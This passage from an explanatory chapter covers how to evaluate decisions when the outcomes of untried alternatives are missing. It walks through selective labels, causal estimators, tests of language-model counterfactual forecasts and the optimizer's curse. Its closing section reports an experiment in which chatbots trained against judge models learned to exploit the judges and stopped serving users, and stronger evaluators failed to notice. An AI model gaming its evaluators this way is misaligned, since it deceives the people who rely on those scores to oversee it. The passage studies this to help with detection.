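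Newer methods are meant to make these comparisons more rigorous. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) describes work by Ben-Michael and colleagues that clarifies and improves on researchers' rules of thumb and applies the new methods to a criminal justice case.

### Estimating a success rate from several panels

Differences between panels can also help to estimate the success rate for a whole group of proposals. With pilot data, the strict panel made 300 grants and had 180 successes, while the lenient panel made 400 and had 210. One formula divides the extra successes by the extra grants:

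(210 − 180) / (400 − 300) = 30%

This is the correct success rate for the extra projects, but the rate for all proposals with pilot data is 48%. Chen and colleagues show exactly when the formula works for a whole group. Among cases with the same recorded features, unrecorded information must not make the panels' disagreement rise or fall with the chance of success. This holds if the file contains everything relevant to success, or if unrecorded information changes every panel's chance of funding a proposal by the same amount. The condition fails here because the panels disagreed only about applicants who interviewed badly. Chen and colleagues consider it too strong for many real cases.

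Combining the worst-case bounds from both panels requires weaker assumptions than the formula does. The strict panel's results allow a success rate from 36% to 76%, and the lenient panel's allow one from 42% (210 out of 500) to 62% (310 out of 500). Both panels received the same mix of proposals, so the true rate must be in both ranges, which puts it between 42% and 62%. The formula's answer of 30% is outside this range, so the funder can conclude that the formula's condition is false. For proposals without pilot data, both panels made the same decisions, so the range remains 10% to 90%.

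In the loan experiment, training on the bounds worked better than training on the formula even when the formula's condition was true. Chen and colleagues suspect this is because the formula divides one estimate by another, which tends to be unstable.

### Treating agreement among experts as a label

If experts always reject a certain kind of case, they may know that it would fail. De-Arteaga and colleagues propose using this agreement to fill in missing outcomes. They first train a model to predict the experts' decisions, which doesn't require outcome labels. When the predicted chance of acceptance is below a small limit, such as 5%, they add the case to the training data and label it a failure.

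They tried this on 83,311 reports to a child maltreatment hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Call workers decide which reports to investigate, and the outcome was whether authorities removed the child from the home within two years. Adding the labels made little difference to the model's measured performance, because there were few reports that the call workers were almost certain to reject.

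They then altered the data so that call workers confidently and correctly rejected many more reports. A model trained only on investigated reports now did badly on the rejected ones, and testing it only on investigated reports did not reveal this.

For the funder, the method has no effect if the file lacks the interviews, because the chances of funding are 60% and 20%, both far above the 5% limit. If the file included the interviews, the committee's rejection of every applicant who interviewed badly would look like expertise. The method would then label all 600 rejected proposals as failures, giving success rates of 36% and 10%. These are the lowest rates the record allows, and they are too low because 100 of the rejected proposals would have succeeded.

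In *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support*, De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues (2021) extend the method to records where only one expert assessed each case. They check whether a confident prediction of the decision depends heavily on one expert's past choices. If it does, they don't treat the prediction as evidence that experts agree.

They tested this version on real emergency-room measurements with simulated decisions by 20 experts. The goal was to identify patients who needed priority care, but the standard model was trained to predict hospitalization, a label that missed some people in severe pain and some older patients. The table shows the chance that a model gives a higher score to a patient who needs priority than to one who doesn't.

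| Simulated experts | Trained on hospitalization only | Experts' agreement added |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accurate on some patients, guessing on others | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| Half of them reject all women | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| All of them reject 80% of women who need priority | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| All of them reject all women | 0.80 | 0.60 |

The method can cope with biases that only some experts have or that affect only some of their decisions. It fails when all the experts share a bias that affects every decision, because their recorded decisions then look the same as ones based on real expertise. These figures come from a simulation in which every patient's hospitalization outcome was known, so they mainly show what expert agreement can add to an imperfect label.

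De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest comparing how often a model selects each group before and after the experts' labels are added. In a simulation where all the experts rejected every woman, the gap between men's and women's selection rates shifted by 59 percentage points, compared with 10 to 21 points in the other biased simulations. A large shift is a warning sign, but it could also mean the experts' labels corrected an earlier bias.

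### Guessing the missing outcomes

Another approach is to have a model guess the missing outcomes and then train on its guesses, which researchers call pseudo-labels. In its simplest form, this doesn't help the funder, because a model trained on the funded projects would predict success rates of 60% and 50% for the rejected proposals, and retraining on those guesses would produce the same rates.

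Chang and Wiens (2024), in *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels*, developed a more careful version for medical records, which often count untested patients as healthy. If doctors test women for heart disease less often than equally ill men, a model trained on such records will underestimate women's risk. Their method has three steps:

1. Train a model on the tested patients only.
2. Use it to give each untested patient a probability of being ill, in place of the "healthy" label.
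3. Retrain on everyone, pushing the estimates down more for untested patients who had a high chance of being tested.

The second and third steps repeat until the estimates stabilize. In simulations and on a partly simulated sepsis detection task, the method reduced differences in performance between groups without making the model worse at ranking patients by risk.

Chang and Wiens assume that the recorded features contain everything needed to predict the illness, apart from chance. They also point out that their method can't learn about patients who had no chance of being tested. The funder's file violates the assumption because the interviews are missing. Even if the interviews were added, the method couldn't learn about applicants who interviewed badly, because the committee never funded any of them.

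Banks have long made similar guesses about the loan applicants they turned down, a practice known as reject inference. One common approach is to assume that rejected applicants would have repaid less often than accepted ones with the same recorded features. The funder could likewise assume that its rejected proposals would have succeeded half as often as similar funded ones, or 30% and 25% of the time. The estimates for all proposals would then be 48% and 30%. The first happens to be correct and the second is 12 points too high, but the funder could not tell from its file which one to trust.

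A bank can sometimes check credit records to see whether applicants it rejected repaid loans from other lenders. The funder could likewise follow declined proposals that received money elsewhere. But the other funders probably chose the stronger proposals, perhaps after their own interviews, so using those projects to judge the rest of the declined proposals would overestimate the quality of the rest.

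## Outcomes of alternatives that were never tried

Even if the funder could estimate Y(fund) correctly for every proposal, it would not know what its money changes, because some of those projects would succeed without it. The value of choosing option a over option b in a given case is a difference:

effect = Y(a) − Y(b)

With successes coded as 1 and failures as 0, the effect on one project is 1 if option a turns a failure into a success, −1 if it does the reverse, and 0 if the result is the same either way. Nobody can observe this number for a single project, but an average effect is easier to estimate:

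average effect = average Y(a) − average Y(b)

The two averages can come from different projects as long as the projects that got a and those that got b are comparable, but in old records they often aren't.

### When help goes to the weakest projects

Suppose the funder has records of another 400 projects, all of which it funded. It gave half of them a mentor, an experienced researcher who met the team every month. Reviewers had rated 200 of the projects strong and 200 weak, and the funder sent most of its mentors to the weak ones.

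| Project | Mentor | Projects | Successes | Success rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Strong | Yes | 50 | 40 | 80% |
| Strong | No | 150 | 105 | 70% |
| Weak | Yes | 150 | 75 | 50% |
| Weak | No | 50 | 15 | 30% |

Overall, 115 of the 200 mentored projects succeeded (57.5%), compared with 120 of the 200 projects without mentors (60%). An evaluator that learned from these totals would advise against mentoring. Yet mentored projects succeeded more often among both the strong projects and the weak ones. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox.

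To estimate the average effect, the funder applies each success rate to all 200 projects of that kind:

everyone mentored: (200 × 80% + 200 × 50%) / 400 = 65%

nobody mentored: (200 × 70% + 200 × 30%) / 400 = 50%

Mentoring therefore raises the success rate by 15 percentage points on average, 10 for strong projects and 20 for weak ones. Adding more projects in the same proportions would not have fixed the raw comparison. With 400,000 projects, mentoring would still appear to lower the success rate by 2.5 points.

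### Asthma and the risk of dying from pneumonia

A medical project in the mid-1990s ran into the same problem. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes how researchers trained models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. One system produced readable rules, including one that predicted a lower risk of death for patients with a history of asthma.

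Hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the care worked so well that these patients died less often than those without asthma. A hospital that used this lower death rate to decide whom to send home would have withheld the care that kept patients with asthma alive.

Neural networks were the most accurate models in the project. On one dataset, they assigned a higher risk to a patient who died than to one who survived 86% of the time, compared with 77% for logistic regression, a much simpler method. The researchers still rejected the networks for use on patients. They could have corrected for asthma, but they couldn't find out what similar mistakes the networks had made. For example, pregnant women might also get more aggressive care, and a network could have learned that pregnancy lowers risk.

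Caruana and colleagues later trained a newer kind of readable model on 9,847 patients from one of the project's datasets, and it learned the asthma pattern again. It also predicted lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, perhaps for the same reason. A doctor can delete the asthma term from such a model or reverse it. Deleting it removes asthma's effect on the predicted risk, but untreated patients with asthma are at much higher risk. An estimate of that extra risk has to come from another source, because the records contain few patients with asthma who went without intensive care.

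Whether the original model is wrong depends on its use. In *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black-Box Models*, slides for a talk, Caruana (2022) calls it a good model for health insurers, who want to know how many patients will die under the usual care. The model needs repair before it can guide treatment. An evaluator trained on outcomes could likewise be used to forecast results or to guide decisions. Forecasting well under the funder's usual decisions doesn't show that it can recommend different ones.

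### The doubly robust estimator

The mentoring calculation was easy because the projects differed in only one recorded way. Real proposals differ in thousands of ways, so the funder has to rely on models. It could train an outcome model to predict success with and without a mentor, or it could model the propensity and use inverse propensity weighting. The doubly robust estimator combines the two approaches and gives the right answer on average if either model is right:

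everyone mentored = average over all projects of m₁(x) + [A / e(x)] × (Y − m₁(x))

nobody mentored = average over all projects of m₀(x) + [(1 − A) / (1 − e(x))] × (Y − m₀(x))

The terms are:

- m₁(x) and m₀(x), the outcome model's predicted chances of success with and without a mentor, for a project with features x;
- A, which is 1 if the project had a mentor and 0 if it didn't;
- e(x), the propensity, here the chance that a project with features x got a mentor;
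- Y, the project's actual result.

Each line starts with a prediction for every project, including those that got the other option. It then corrects the predictions using the projects whose result under this option is known. For a mentored project, Y − m₁(x) is the prediction error. Dividing by e(x) gives more weight to errors on kinds of projects that rarely got a mentor, as in inverse propensity weighting.

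Suppose the outcome model ignores strength and predicts 57.5% for every mentored project, but the propensities are right (25% for strong projects and 75% for weak ones). The 50 strong mentored projects did 22.5 points better than predicted, and each counts 4 times. The 150 weak ones did 7.5 points worse, and each counts 1.33 times. The estimate is

57.5 + (50 × 4 × 22.5 − 150 × 1.33 × 7.5) / 400 = 57.5 + 7.5 = 65%

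Suppose instead that the outcome model is right and the propensity model wrongly gives every project a 50% chance of a mentor. The prediction errors then average zero within each kind of project, so the wrong weights don't bias the estimate. The table shows every combination.

| Outcome model | Propensity model | Everyone mentored | Nobody mentored | Estimated effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
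| Right | Right | 65% | 50% | +15 points |
| Ignores strength | Right | 65% | 50% | +15 points |
| Right | Ignores strength | 65% | 50% | +15 points |
| Ignores strength | Ignores strength | 57.5% | 60% | −2.5 points |

In the last row, the estimator returns the misleading raw comparison. It does the same if the reviewers' ratings are missing from the file, because then neither model can account for strength. The estimator still works if one model is wrong, but unrecorded information makes both wrong.

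A language model can help run a causal analysis of observational data even if it can't guess the answer. *A Human-Augmenting Agentic Workflow for Observational Causal Inference* (Chou et al., 2026) tested a model on synthetic datasets with known effects. The model's answers were unrelated to the true effects when it had only a prompt, but it recovered the true effects in nine of ten datasets when it had statistical tools.

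### Projects that always got the same decision

All these methods need overlap, meaning every kind of project must have had some chance of each option. If the funder had given every weak project a mentor, the weight for weak projects without one would be undefined, as it was for applicants who interviewed badly. The funder could still estimate the effect on strong projects but would have to guess for weak ones.

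Near-failures of overlap are harder to notice because the formula still produces a number. Suppose only 2 of the 200 weak projects had gone without a mentor. Each would count 100 times, so a single lucky success would add 25 points to the estimated success rate if none of the 400 projects had a mentor. A flexible outcome model can hide the problem by extending a pattern from strong projects to weak ones with little sign of uncertainty. The funder should therefore look at the propensities before looking at the effect, and leave out kinds of projects that nearly always got the same treatment.

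### How much unrecorded information would change the answer

The 15-point estimate also assumes that, among equally strong projects, the funder's choice of whom to mentor was unrelated to the projects' prospects. Perhaps the funder favoured teams whose leader worked on the project full time, and nobody recorded this.

Schulte and Poupart (2024), in *Why Online Reinforcement Learning is Causal*, describe a system that learns to drive from recordings of a human driver. The human brakes partly in response to the tail light of the car ahead, which isn't in the recordings, so the system misjudges the effects of braking and accelerating. They argue that a system learning from its own actions avoids this problem, because it has access to everything that influenced its choices. If an evaluator assigned future mentors using only recorded features and a random draw, the funder's new records would also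 avoid the problem, though its old ones would still have it.

Without assumptions about the missing results, worst-case bounds can't show whether mentors raise or lower the success rate. The rate could be anywhere from 28.75% to 78.75% with mentors and from 30% to 80% without them, so the effect could be between −51.25 and +48.75 percentage points. For a yes-or-no outcome, this range is always 100 points wide and includes zero.

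Sensitivity analysis asks a more useful question, which is how strong an unrecorded influence would have to be to change the conclusion. In a simple version, the trait adds the same amount to every project's chance of success, and the error is

error in the effect = (how much the trait raises success) × (how much more common it is among mentored projects of the same strength)

Suppose having a full-time leader raises a project's chance of success by 20 percentage points and is 25 points more common among mentored projects. The error is then 0.20 × 0.25 = 5 points, so the true effect of mentoring would be 10 points instead of 15. To explain away all 15 points, the error would have to be three times as large, for example if a full-time leader raised the chance of success by 40 points and was 37.5 points more common among mentored projects.

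The funder can judge whether that is plausible by comparison with a trait it did record. Ignoring strength changed the estimate by 17.5 points, from +15 to −2.5. An unrecorded trait would have to distort the comparison almost as much for mentoring to have no effect. The funder may consider that unlikely if reviewers' ratings are its best predictor of success, but sensitivity analysis can't show whether such a trait exists.

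### Natural experiments

Sometimes a rule or an accident decides who gets which option, largely regardless of how well they would do. In Israel, a rule caps school classes at 40 pupils, so a school with 40 pupils in a year can teach them in one large class, while a school with 41 needs two small ones. Economists have used this rule to study class size because the two schools are otherwise similar.

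The funder would have a similar natural experiment if it had given a mentor to every project with a review score below 60. Projects that scored 59 and 61 are nearly the same, so a gap in their success rates would mostly reflect mentoring. This holds only if nothing else changes at a score of 60 and no reviewer lowered a score to get a favourite team a mentor.

Natural experiments don't require recording every influence, but they use only a small part of the data. To detect a 15-point effect reliably, the funder would need about 170 projects just below the cutoff and 170 just above it. The result would also apply only to borderline projects. If mentoring helps weak projects more than strong ones, the effect at a score of 60 could be quite different from the effect at 30.

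### From an average to a single decision

Even a perfect estimate for a group leaves much uncertain about any one member. Among strong projects, mentoring raises the success rate from 70% to 80%. It might rescue 10% of projects and harm none, or it might rescue 30% and ruin 20%, for instance by steering good teams away from unusual plans. A randomized trial would show only the two success rates, so it couldn't distinguish these cases.

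Schulte and Poupart distinguish "what-if" questions from hindsight questions, which also take into account what happened after a decision. "Would a mentor help strong projects like this one?" is a what-if question, and the funder can answer it from its success rates. "This strong project failed without a mentor. Would a mentor have saved it?" is a hindsight question. The rates alone show only that a mentor would have saved between 10 and 30 of every 30 such projects, so the probability is anywhere between 33% and 100%. Schulte and Poupart show that answering hindsight questions requires a model of how the outcome comes about, even for a system that learns from its own actions.

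Large strategic decisions are harder still, since there may be no group of similar cases to average over. *RehearsalBench* (Siddiqui and Perera, 2026) gives the example of the Commonwealth Bank of Australia, which announced in July 2025 that an AI voice bot would replace 45 customer-service jobs. The staff union reported rising call volumes, and in August the bank reversed the decision. The bank had no set of 200 similar banks, half of them with the bot, from which to estimate the bot's effect. Other companies' experience with bots is relevant, but how far it applies to this bank is a matter of judgement.

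### Asking a language model for the missing outcome

Language models are trained on accounts of many decisions, so a funder might ask one what would have happened under an alternative that was never tried. It is hard to check whether the answer is right.

Yang (2024), in *Counterfactual Analysis via Large Language Models*, asked how loans would have turned out at other interest rates. The paper is dated June 2024 but appeared online only in August 2026, and its main model, GPT-3.5, is now very old. The data came from 894,013 three-year loans on the lending site LendingClub. For each test loan, the prompt contained the borrower's details, the actual result, a new interest rate and a statistical model's prediction at that rate. GPT-3.5 then played four credit experts who discussed the case until they agreed.

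In one example, a borrower repaid a loan at 14.99% interest in 36 months. The statistical model predicted that the borrower would have repaid it in 8 months at 13.08%, and GPT-3.5 predicted 22 months. Of the test loans, 12.34% defaulted. At the alternative rates, which averaged 0.2 percentage points lower, the statistical model predicted that 6.22% would default and GPT-3.5 predicted 9.65%.

Nobody knows which prediction is more accurate, because no borrower had the same loan at both interest rates. Yang therefore tested whether GPT-3.5 could predict actual returns, using 10,000 loans. After a statistical correction, its best predictions explained 2.84% of the variation, compared with 3.48% for a standard machine-learning method. Yang also checked whether the predictions were logically consistent. A borrower who defaulted should still default at a higher interest rate, and 85.3% of the relevant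 predictions followed this rule. A borrower who repaid should still repay at a lower interest rate, and 99.6% of the relevant predictions were consistent with this.

The consistency test is too easy to pass. A model that always repeated the actual result would follow both rules every time, even though it predicts that interest rates have no effect.

Predicting actual outcomes isn't enough either. Batistoni, Beretta and colleagues (2026) found this in *Synthetic Participants for Real Interventions*, using two randomized trials that encouraged COVID-19 vaccination in Ghana and Sweden. They trained four open-weight models on a fifth of each trial's participants and had the models predict whether the rest got vaccinated. The predictions closely matched the vaccination rate in most of the trials' groups. In Sweden, the models' error on individual predictions was also 15% to 17% lower than the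 error from predicting the group's average for everyone.

But the models did not learn the interventions' effects. A payment of 200 Swedish kronor raised vaccination by 4.7 percentage points, while the models predicted an increase of 1.6 to 2.8 points. Across all the interventions, their errors were statistically indistinguishable from those of a forecast of no effect. Batistoni and colleagues point out that a 5-point effect changes the Brier score by only about 0.002. Estimating effects correctly therefore does very little to improve the score of a model trained to predict outcomes, and the funder could easily assume that a model that forecasts well can also evaluate the funder's options well.

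### Policies with surprising effects

Researchers can check predicted effects on groups against published experiments. *Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong* (He, 2026) collected 40 policies whose effects had been estimated through randomized trials or natural experiments, and treated the published findings as the truth. Some findings are surprising. For example, more parents came late after Israeli daycare centres began fining late pickups. Four models answered questions about what would have happened without each policy, ten times with each of five kinds of prompt, for a total of 8,000 answers.

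The models' overall accuracy of 79.6% is inflated by 14 yes-or-no questions, on which they scored 98.7% and the correct answer was always "no". On the other 26 questions, they had to choose between an increase, a decrease and no significant change, and they scored 69.3%, compared with 33% for random guessing.

| Model | All three-way questions | Surprising effects only |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.2 | 94.3% | 94.5% |
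| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 69.6% | 73.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 61.7% | 64.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 51.7% | 43.2% |

The paper's main claim is that step-by-step reasoning helps less when the correct answer is counterintuitive. Reasoning raised accuracy on three-way questions by 26.7 points for obvious effects and 13.8 for surprising ones. However, the models were about as accurate on surprising effects overall (69%) as on obvious ones (68.2%), and GPT-5.2 did well on both. Some errors may have come from the wording of the prompts, which asked what would have happened if a policy had *not* existed. A model that got the policy's effect right but missed the "not" would give the opposite answer. When the correct answer was an increase, 72% of the wrong answers were a decrease.

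When the prompt mentioned analysts who believed the policy had no effect, accuracy on questions with three possible answers fell to 34.2%, about the same as guessing. Funders should therefore leave their own opinions out when they ask a model about an alternative.

The policies were also famous enough that the models had probably read about them. The paper argues that the models weren't simply recalling results, because they did no better on more heavily cited studies, but 40 well-known cases are weak evidence for this. *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (Vivalt, 2026) avoids the problem by using results that became public only after the models' training cutoffs. The models read the researchers' published plans and forecast the size of each effect. Nearly all the studies were randomized trials.

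GPT-6 Astra forecast 862 effects from 21 papers released since May 2026. Its median error was 0.053 standard deviations of the outcome. Its mean squared error was 0.021, compared with 0.040 for always predicting no effect and 0.035 for predicting the average effect in the other papers.

This is the best evidence that a language model can estimate effects it hasn't read about. Vivalt's models were much newer than those of Batistoni and colleagues, and they forecast average effects directly instead of simulating each participant. Vivalt's sample also covers many more interventions, which makes it easier to distinguish a good forecast from a forecast of no effect. But the models forecast average effects in studies that someone had planned in detail, and the forecasts were more accurate when the plans were longer. A funder choosing between two strategies rarely has such a plan for either.

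### Running every alternative: *Software World Models*

Software is unusual in that a researcher can try one option, restore the system exactly as it was and try another. *Software World Models* (Su, Hu et al., 2026) uses this to train a model on the outcomes of both options. The model predicts what else will break when an AI agent changes one part of a large software system. The agent's own tests may all pass even though the change breaks another program that depends on that part.

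For each starting state, Su and colleagues ran several alternative changes and recorded which components each one broke. They trained a language model with 3 billion parameters on 360 such records, then gave it 40 tasks in simulated systems it had not seen. The model had to decide which components to update before making a change. Its score started at 1 and lost 0.25 for every service left broken, 0.05 for every preventive update and 0.05 for making the change. A preventive update therefore raises the expected score when the chance of breakage is above 0.05/0.25 = 20%.

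They also tested the method on real software libraries, where the dependent packages' own test suites showed what had broken.

| Agent | Score, simulated systems | Services broken per task | Score, real libraries | Services broken per task |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 0.721 | 0.600 | 0.453 | 0.387 |
| After training | 0.773 | 0.363 | 0.613 | 0.309 |

The improvement was consistent across training runs, but Su and colleagues note that they would need a comparison with ordinary fine-tuning to show that it came from learning consequences. Four of the six authors list an affiliation with CausalDynamics.com, so they may have a commercial interest in the method.

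A map of the known dependencies predicted breakages better than the trained model where the map was complete, but the model was better at finding breakages through connections missing from the map. In a related test, acting on the model's predictions scored 0.757, compared with 0.685 for acting on the map. Running a real check on every dependent component scored higher than both, at 0.826 with a penalty of 0.01 per check and 0.780 with a penalty of 0.02. Prediction is therefore worthwhile only where real checks take a lot of time or resources.

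A funder can't return to 2019 and fund a different set of projects, but it could use a simulated world, which can be rerun with a different decision. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and colleagues, 2026) gave language models reports on four simulated epidemics and asked how many people would become infected if a vaccination campaign began the next day. It ran each epidemic 1,000 times to find the true range of outcomes. All 23 models compared beat a simple forecast that ignored the vaccine. Without vaccination, however, only 7 of 24 models beat a textbook set of equations for how epidemics spread. Where people understand a mechanism well enough to write equations for it, those equations may be a better source for the missing outcome than a language model.

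### Simulated banks and real changes: *RehearsalBench*

Siddiqui and Perera used simulation to test language models on business decisions like the Commonwealth Bank's. They built a simulator of a bank's call centre from its 1999 call records and checked it against later months at the same bank and against records from a US bank. They then generated 14 fictional banks. Ten models read each bank's management reports and chose a plan, which could include new shifts, callbacks for waiting customers or an AI voice agent. In a separate conversation, each model forecast the effects of the same list of changes. The simulator replayed the same sequences of calls with and without each change, and the difference between the two replays was treated as the change's true effect.

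Seven of the nine models that completed enough runs to be ranked chose plans that cost 5% to 7% less than making no change. When forecasting effects, all nine had error scores 53% to 77% lower than a baseline that predicted no effect. On average, every model got the direction of each effect right, but all of them overstated the size of three effects.

| Change | Outcome | Models' average forecasts | Simulator |
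| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI voice agent | Customers who have to call again | +0.46 to +0.58 points | +0.10 points |
| Callbacks | Average wait | −1.1 to −5.4 seconds | −0.2 seconds |
| AI assistance for staff | Length of a call | −9.0 to −12.6 seconds | −8.6 seconds |

The estimate of the voice agent's effect is only as reliable as the simulator's assumptions. The old call records contain no AI voice agents, so Siddiqui and Perera based the agents' effects on published ranges and, where no measurements existed, on their own assumptions. The models' forecasts may be five times too high, or the simulator may be too optimistic about voice agents.

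Sales material is another possible cause. Each bank's documents included a note from a voice-agent vendor, and models could request vendors' figures, which overstated the true effects by up to about six times. The sales material could explain why the models expected too much from callbacks and AI assistance, but not why they expected too many repeat calls. Liang and colleagues kept the chatbot's claims out of their simulated outcomes in RLHS for a similar reason.

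At two of the banks, no available plan reliably beat the existing arrangements, yet no model explicitly advised keeping them. Gemini 3.8 Flash left operations unchanged in 75% of its runs, but mostly at banks where a change would have helped.

Siddiqui and Perera then tested whether the models that forecast best in the simulator also forecast real changes best. They collected 33 such changes: 16 at open-source software teams adopting AI coding tools, nine at government call centres, six from randomized workplace trials and two at the US bank. Since models might have memorized the results, they disguised the names and dates and rescaled the figures. They also asked each model to recall the outcomes and excluded 29 model-change pairs in which the model seemed able to do so.

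Across 12 models, the two rankings had a correlation of 0.92 (95% range 0.50 to 0.92), where 1 would mean the same order. Leaving out the two changes at the US bank lowered the correlation to 0.73. At least eight of the models also beat a no-change forecast with realistic uncertainty.

This is encouraging, but it is weaker evidence about effects than it first appears. For the 27 changes that weren't randomized trials, the test uses the difference between before and after as the true effect. If waiting times fell from 60 seconds to 50 after a change but would have fallen to 52 anyway, the effect was 2 seconds, but the test would count it as 10. A model could therefore do well by predicting trends. The correlation also compares models with one another, so it doesn't show how accurate any single forecast is. Siddiqui and Perera add that part of the agreement may come from how well models judge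 their own uncertainty, since doing this well improves scores in both tests.

Siddiqui works for Afterflow, the company that publishes the leaderboard, and so has a commercial interest in the benchmark's reputation. Siddiqui and Perera don't say what Afterflow sells. The simulator, the scoring code and the details of the real changes are private, so outsiders can't check the results. Siddiqui and Perera fixed most of their criteria for agreement before running the benchmark, but settled on the final set of 33 changes only after they had its results.

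### Correcting a model's forecasts with a small trial

The funder can use a language model's forecasts without trusting them. Suppose it gives mentors to a random half of its next 200 projects. Before the projects start, it asks the model for each project's chance of success with a mentor and without one. These forecasts take the place of m₁(x) and m₀(x) in the doubly robust estimator, and the propensity is exactly 0.5 because the funder set it. The estimated effect is then right on average however bad the forecasts are. Good forecasts make it more precise, because they account for some of the differences between projects that would otherwise add noise to the estimate.

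Batistoni and colleagues tested a related method on their vaccination trials, using forecasts to supplement a sample of people whose results were known. In Sweden, the best forecasts improved precision as much as adding 15% more participants would have, or about 250 people on top of 1,657. A simple regression on answers to four questions about attitudes to vaccines did almost as well. In Ghana, where little in the records predicted who would get vaccinated, the forecasts brought no such gain. The funder should therefore try a simple statistical model first, but it would still have to wait years for the results of its 200 projects.

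## What happens when decisions are optimised against the evaluator

An evaluator can forecast past results well and still lead to bad decisions. Tests on old records measure its errors across all the recorded options. A funder that acts on the scores picks only the highest-scoring options, which are the ones the evaluator is most likely to have overrated.

### Picking the highest score

Suppose proposals' true chances of success average 40%, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. The evaluator scores each proposal at its true chance plus a random error, which also has a standard deviation of 10 points. The errors average zero, so the evaluator is neither optimistic nor pessimistic overall. The funder picks the proposal with the highest score.

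| Proposals to choose from | Winner's average score | Winner's true chance of success |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 10 | 62% | 51% |
| 100 | 75% | 58% |

Choosing by score helps, since 58% is much better than 40%, but the funder gets only half the improvement it was promised. Decision analysts call this the optimizer's curse. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives a formula for its size:

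overstatement = (1 − h²) × σ × κ

Here σ is the standard deviation of the scores (14.1 points in the example), and h² is the share of their variance that comes from real differences (one half). κ is how many standard deviations the best score typically lies above the average, which is 1.54 for 10 proposals and 2.51 for 100. With 100 proposals, the overstatement is 0.5 × 14.1 × 2.51, or about 18 points.

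Auctions have the same problem, because the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the prize's value. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) mentions classroom auctions of a jar worth $8.00, in which the average winning bid was $10.01.

Uneven errors also distort which proposals are chosen. Suppose every proposal in two fields has a 40% chance of success, and the evaluator's errors have a standard deviation of 5 points in the familiar field and 20 in the unfamiliar one. About 16% of the unfamiliar proposals will score above 60%, but almost none of the familiar ones will, so the top of the list will come almost entirely from the field where the evaluator is less accurate.

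An evaluator can do well on the usual test, which is how closely its scores correlate with reference scores across all answers, and still choose badly between answers to the same prompt. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) used GPT-5 to score four answers to each of 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. Across all the answers, GPT-5's scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores supplied with the data, which many developers would consider acceptable. Among answers to the same prompt, the correlation was only 0.27. Picking the answer GPT-5 scored highest gave 21% of the improvement over random choice that perfect selection would have given.

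Most of the variation in scores was between prompts. Some prompts get poor answers from every model, and a judge that recognizes these prompts has a higher overall correlation without being better at choosing among the four answers. GPT-5 also used only about 20 different scores, so it gave both answers the same score in 67% of the pairs it had to separate. In an example from Landesberg, four answers have true qualities of 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. If a judge gives all four the same score, the choice is random and the average quality of the chosen answer is 0.74.

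Asking GPT-5 to compare two answers directly worked much better than scoring each one separately. On 7,000 pairs, ties fell from 60% to 4%, and the share of the possible improvement achieved rose from 21% to 61%. But some of these pairs were deliberately easy, and direct comparison did not always help in stricter tests with four answers.

A funder's evaluator could similarly look good just by learning that some fields have higher success rates than others. If the funder has a fixed budget for each field, that knowledge doesn't help it choose between proposals within a field. The funder should test the evaluator on proposals that competed for the same money.

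### Gains that exist only in the model

The funder could correct the scores in the first example by moving each one halfway towards the average, which turns the winner's 75% into 58%. A well-calibrated evaluator's scores already include this correction. But an evaluator that is well calibrated on past decisions may not be well calibrated on new ones.

*Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) gives a simple example of a model that fits the data well but leads to a bad decision. Put in terms of a drug, suppose the benefit rises steadily with the dose, reaches 100 at 99% of the maximum dose and then drops to zero at the maximum. Researchers test doses spread evenly over the whole range and fit a straight line through the origin. The line fits well, with a typical error of less than 6. Its predicted benefit is highest at the maximum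 dose, so the researchers choose that dose, expecting a benefit of 99.5 when the true benefit is zero. More data would not help, because a straight line can't fit both the rise and the drop. Checking the choice against a second line fitted to separate data wouldn't help either, because that line would be wrong in the same way.

Bastani and colleagues also simulated a real use of such models, in which an algorithm predicts each refugee's chance of finding work in different cities and recommends where to send them. They built the artificial data so that no way of assigning refugees could beat random assignment. The standard evaluation method, which estimates the benefit of following a model from the model's own predictions, still produced estimated employment gains of about 60%. They also examined 55 papers on data-driven decisions in *Management Science* and found that 53 estimated gains from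 a model in this way.

### Training a model to score well

Developers can also train a second model to produce options that the evaluator scores highly. This searches far more widely than picking from a list, so it is more likely to find options that the evaluator badly misjudges.

Suppose one proposal in 100 has some feature that earns it the top score although the project can't succeed. A funder choosing from 10 of the proposals in the first table would have about a 10% chance of seeing one like this, and the winner's true chance of success would be 46%. With 100 proposals, the chance of seeing one would be 63%, and the winner's true chance of success would fall to 21%, which is worse than choosing at random, even though the winning score would be higher.

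Liu and colleagues observed a similar pattern in an experiment with chatbots. They treated a large model, gpt-oss-120b, as the standard of quality and trained smaller judges to imitate its scores. They then trained chatbots to score well with those judges.

When the judges gave scores without reasoning first, most of the chatbots eventually got the highest possible score from them. The large model's scores for these chatbots rose at first and then fell. Using larger judges delayed the fall but did not prevent it. Penalising the chatbot for moving too far from its original behaviour did not prevent it either, nor did giving the judge detailed marking criteria. The largest of these judges had looked reliable before training began, when its agreement with the large model was 0.88 (1 would be perfect).

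One chatbot trained with judges that reasoned before scoring consistently exploited weaknesses in the judges instead of doing what users had asked. The researchers discovered this by reading 100 of its answers. The chatbots' scores from the large model had kept rising, which made reasoning judges seem to solve the problem, and the same chatbot did very well on a public benchmark that used a different model as its judge. Checking a system with another language model, even a stronger one, may therefore not reveal that it has learned to exploit its evaluator.

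### Scientific Thinker

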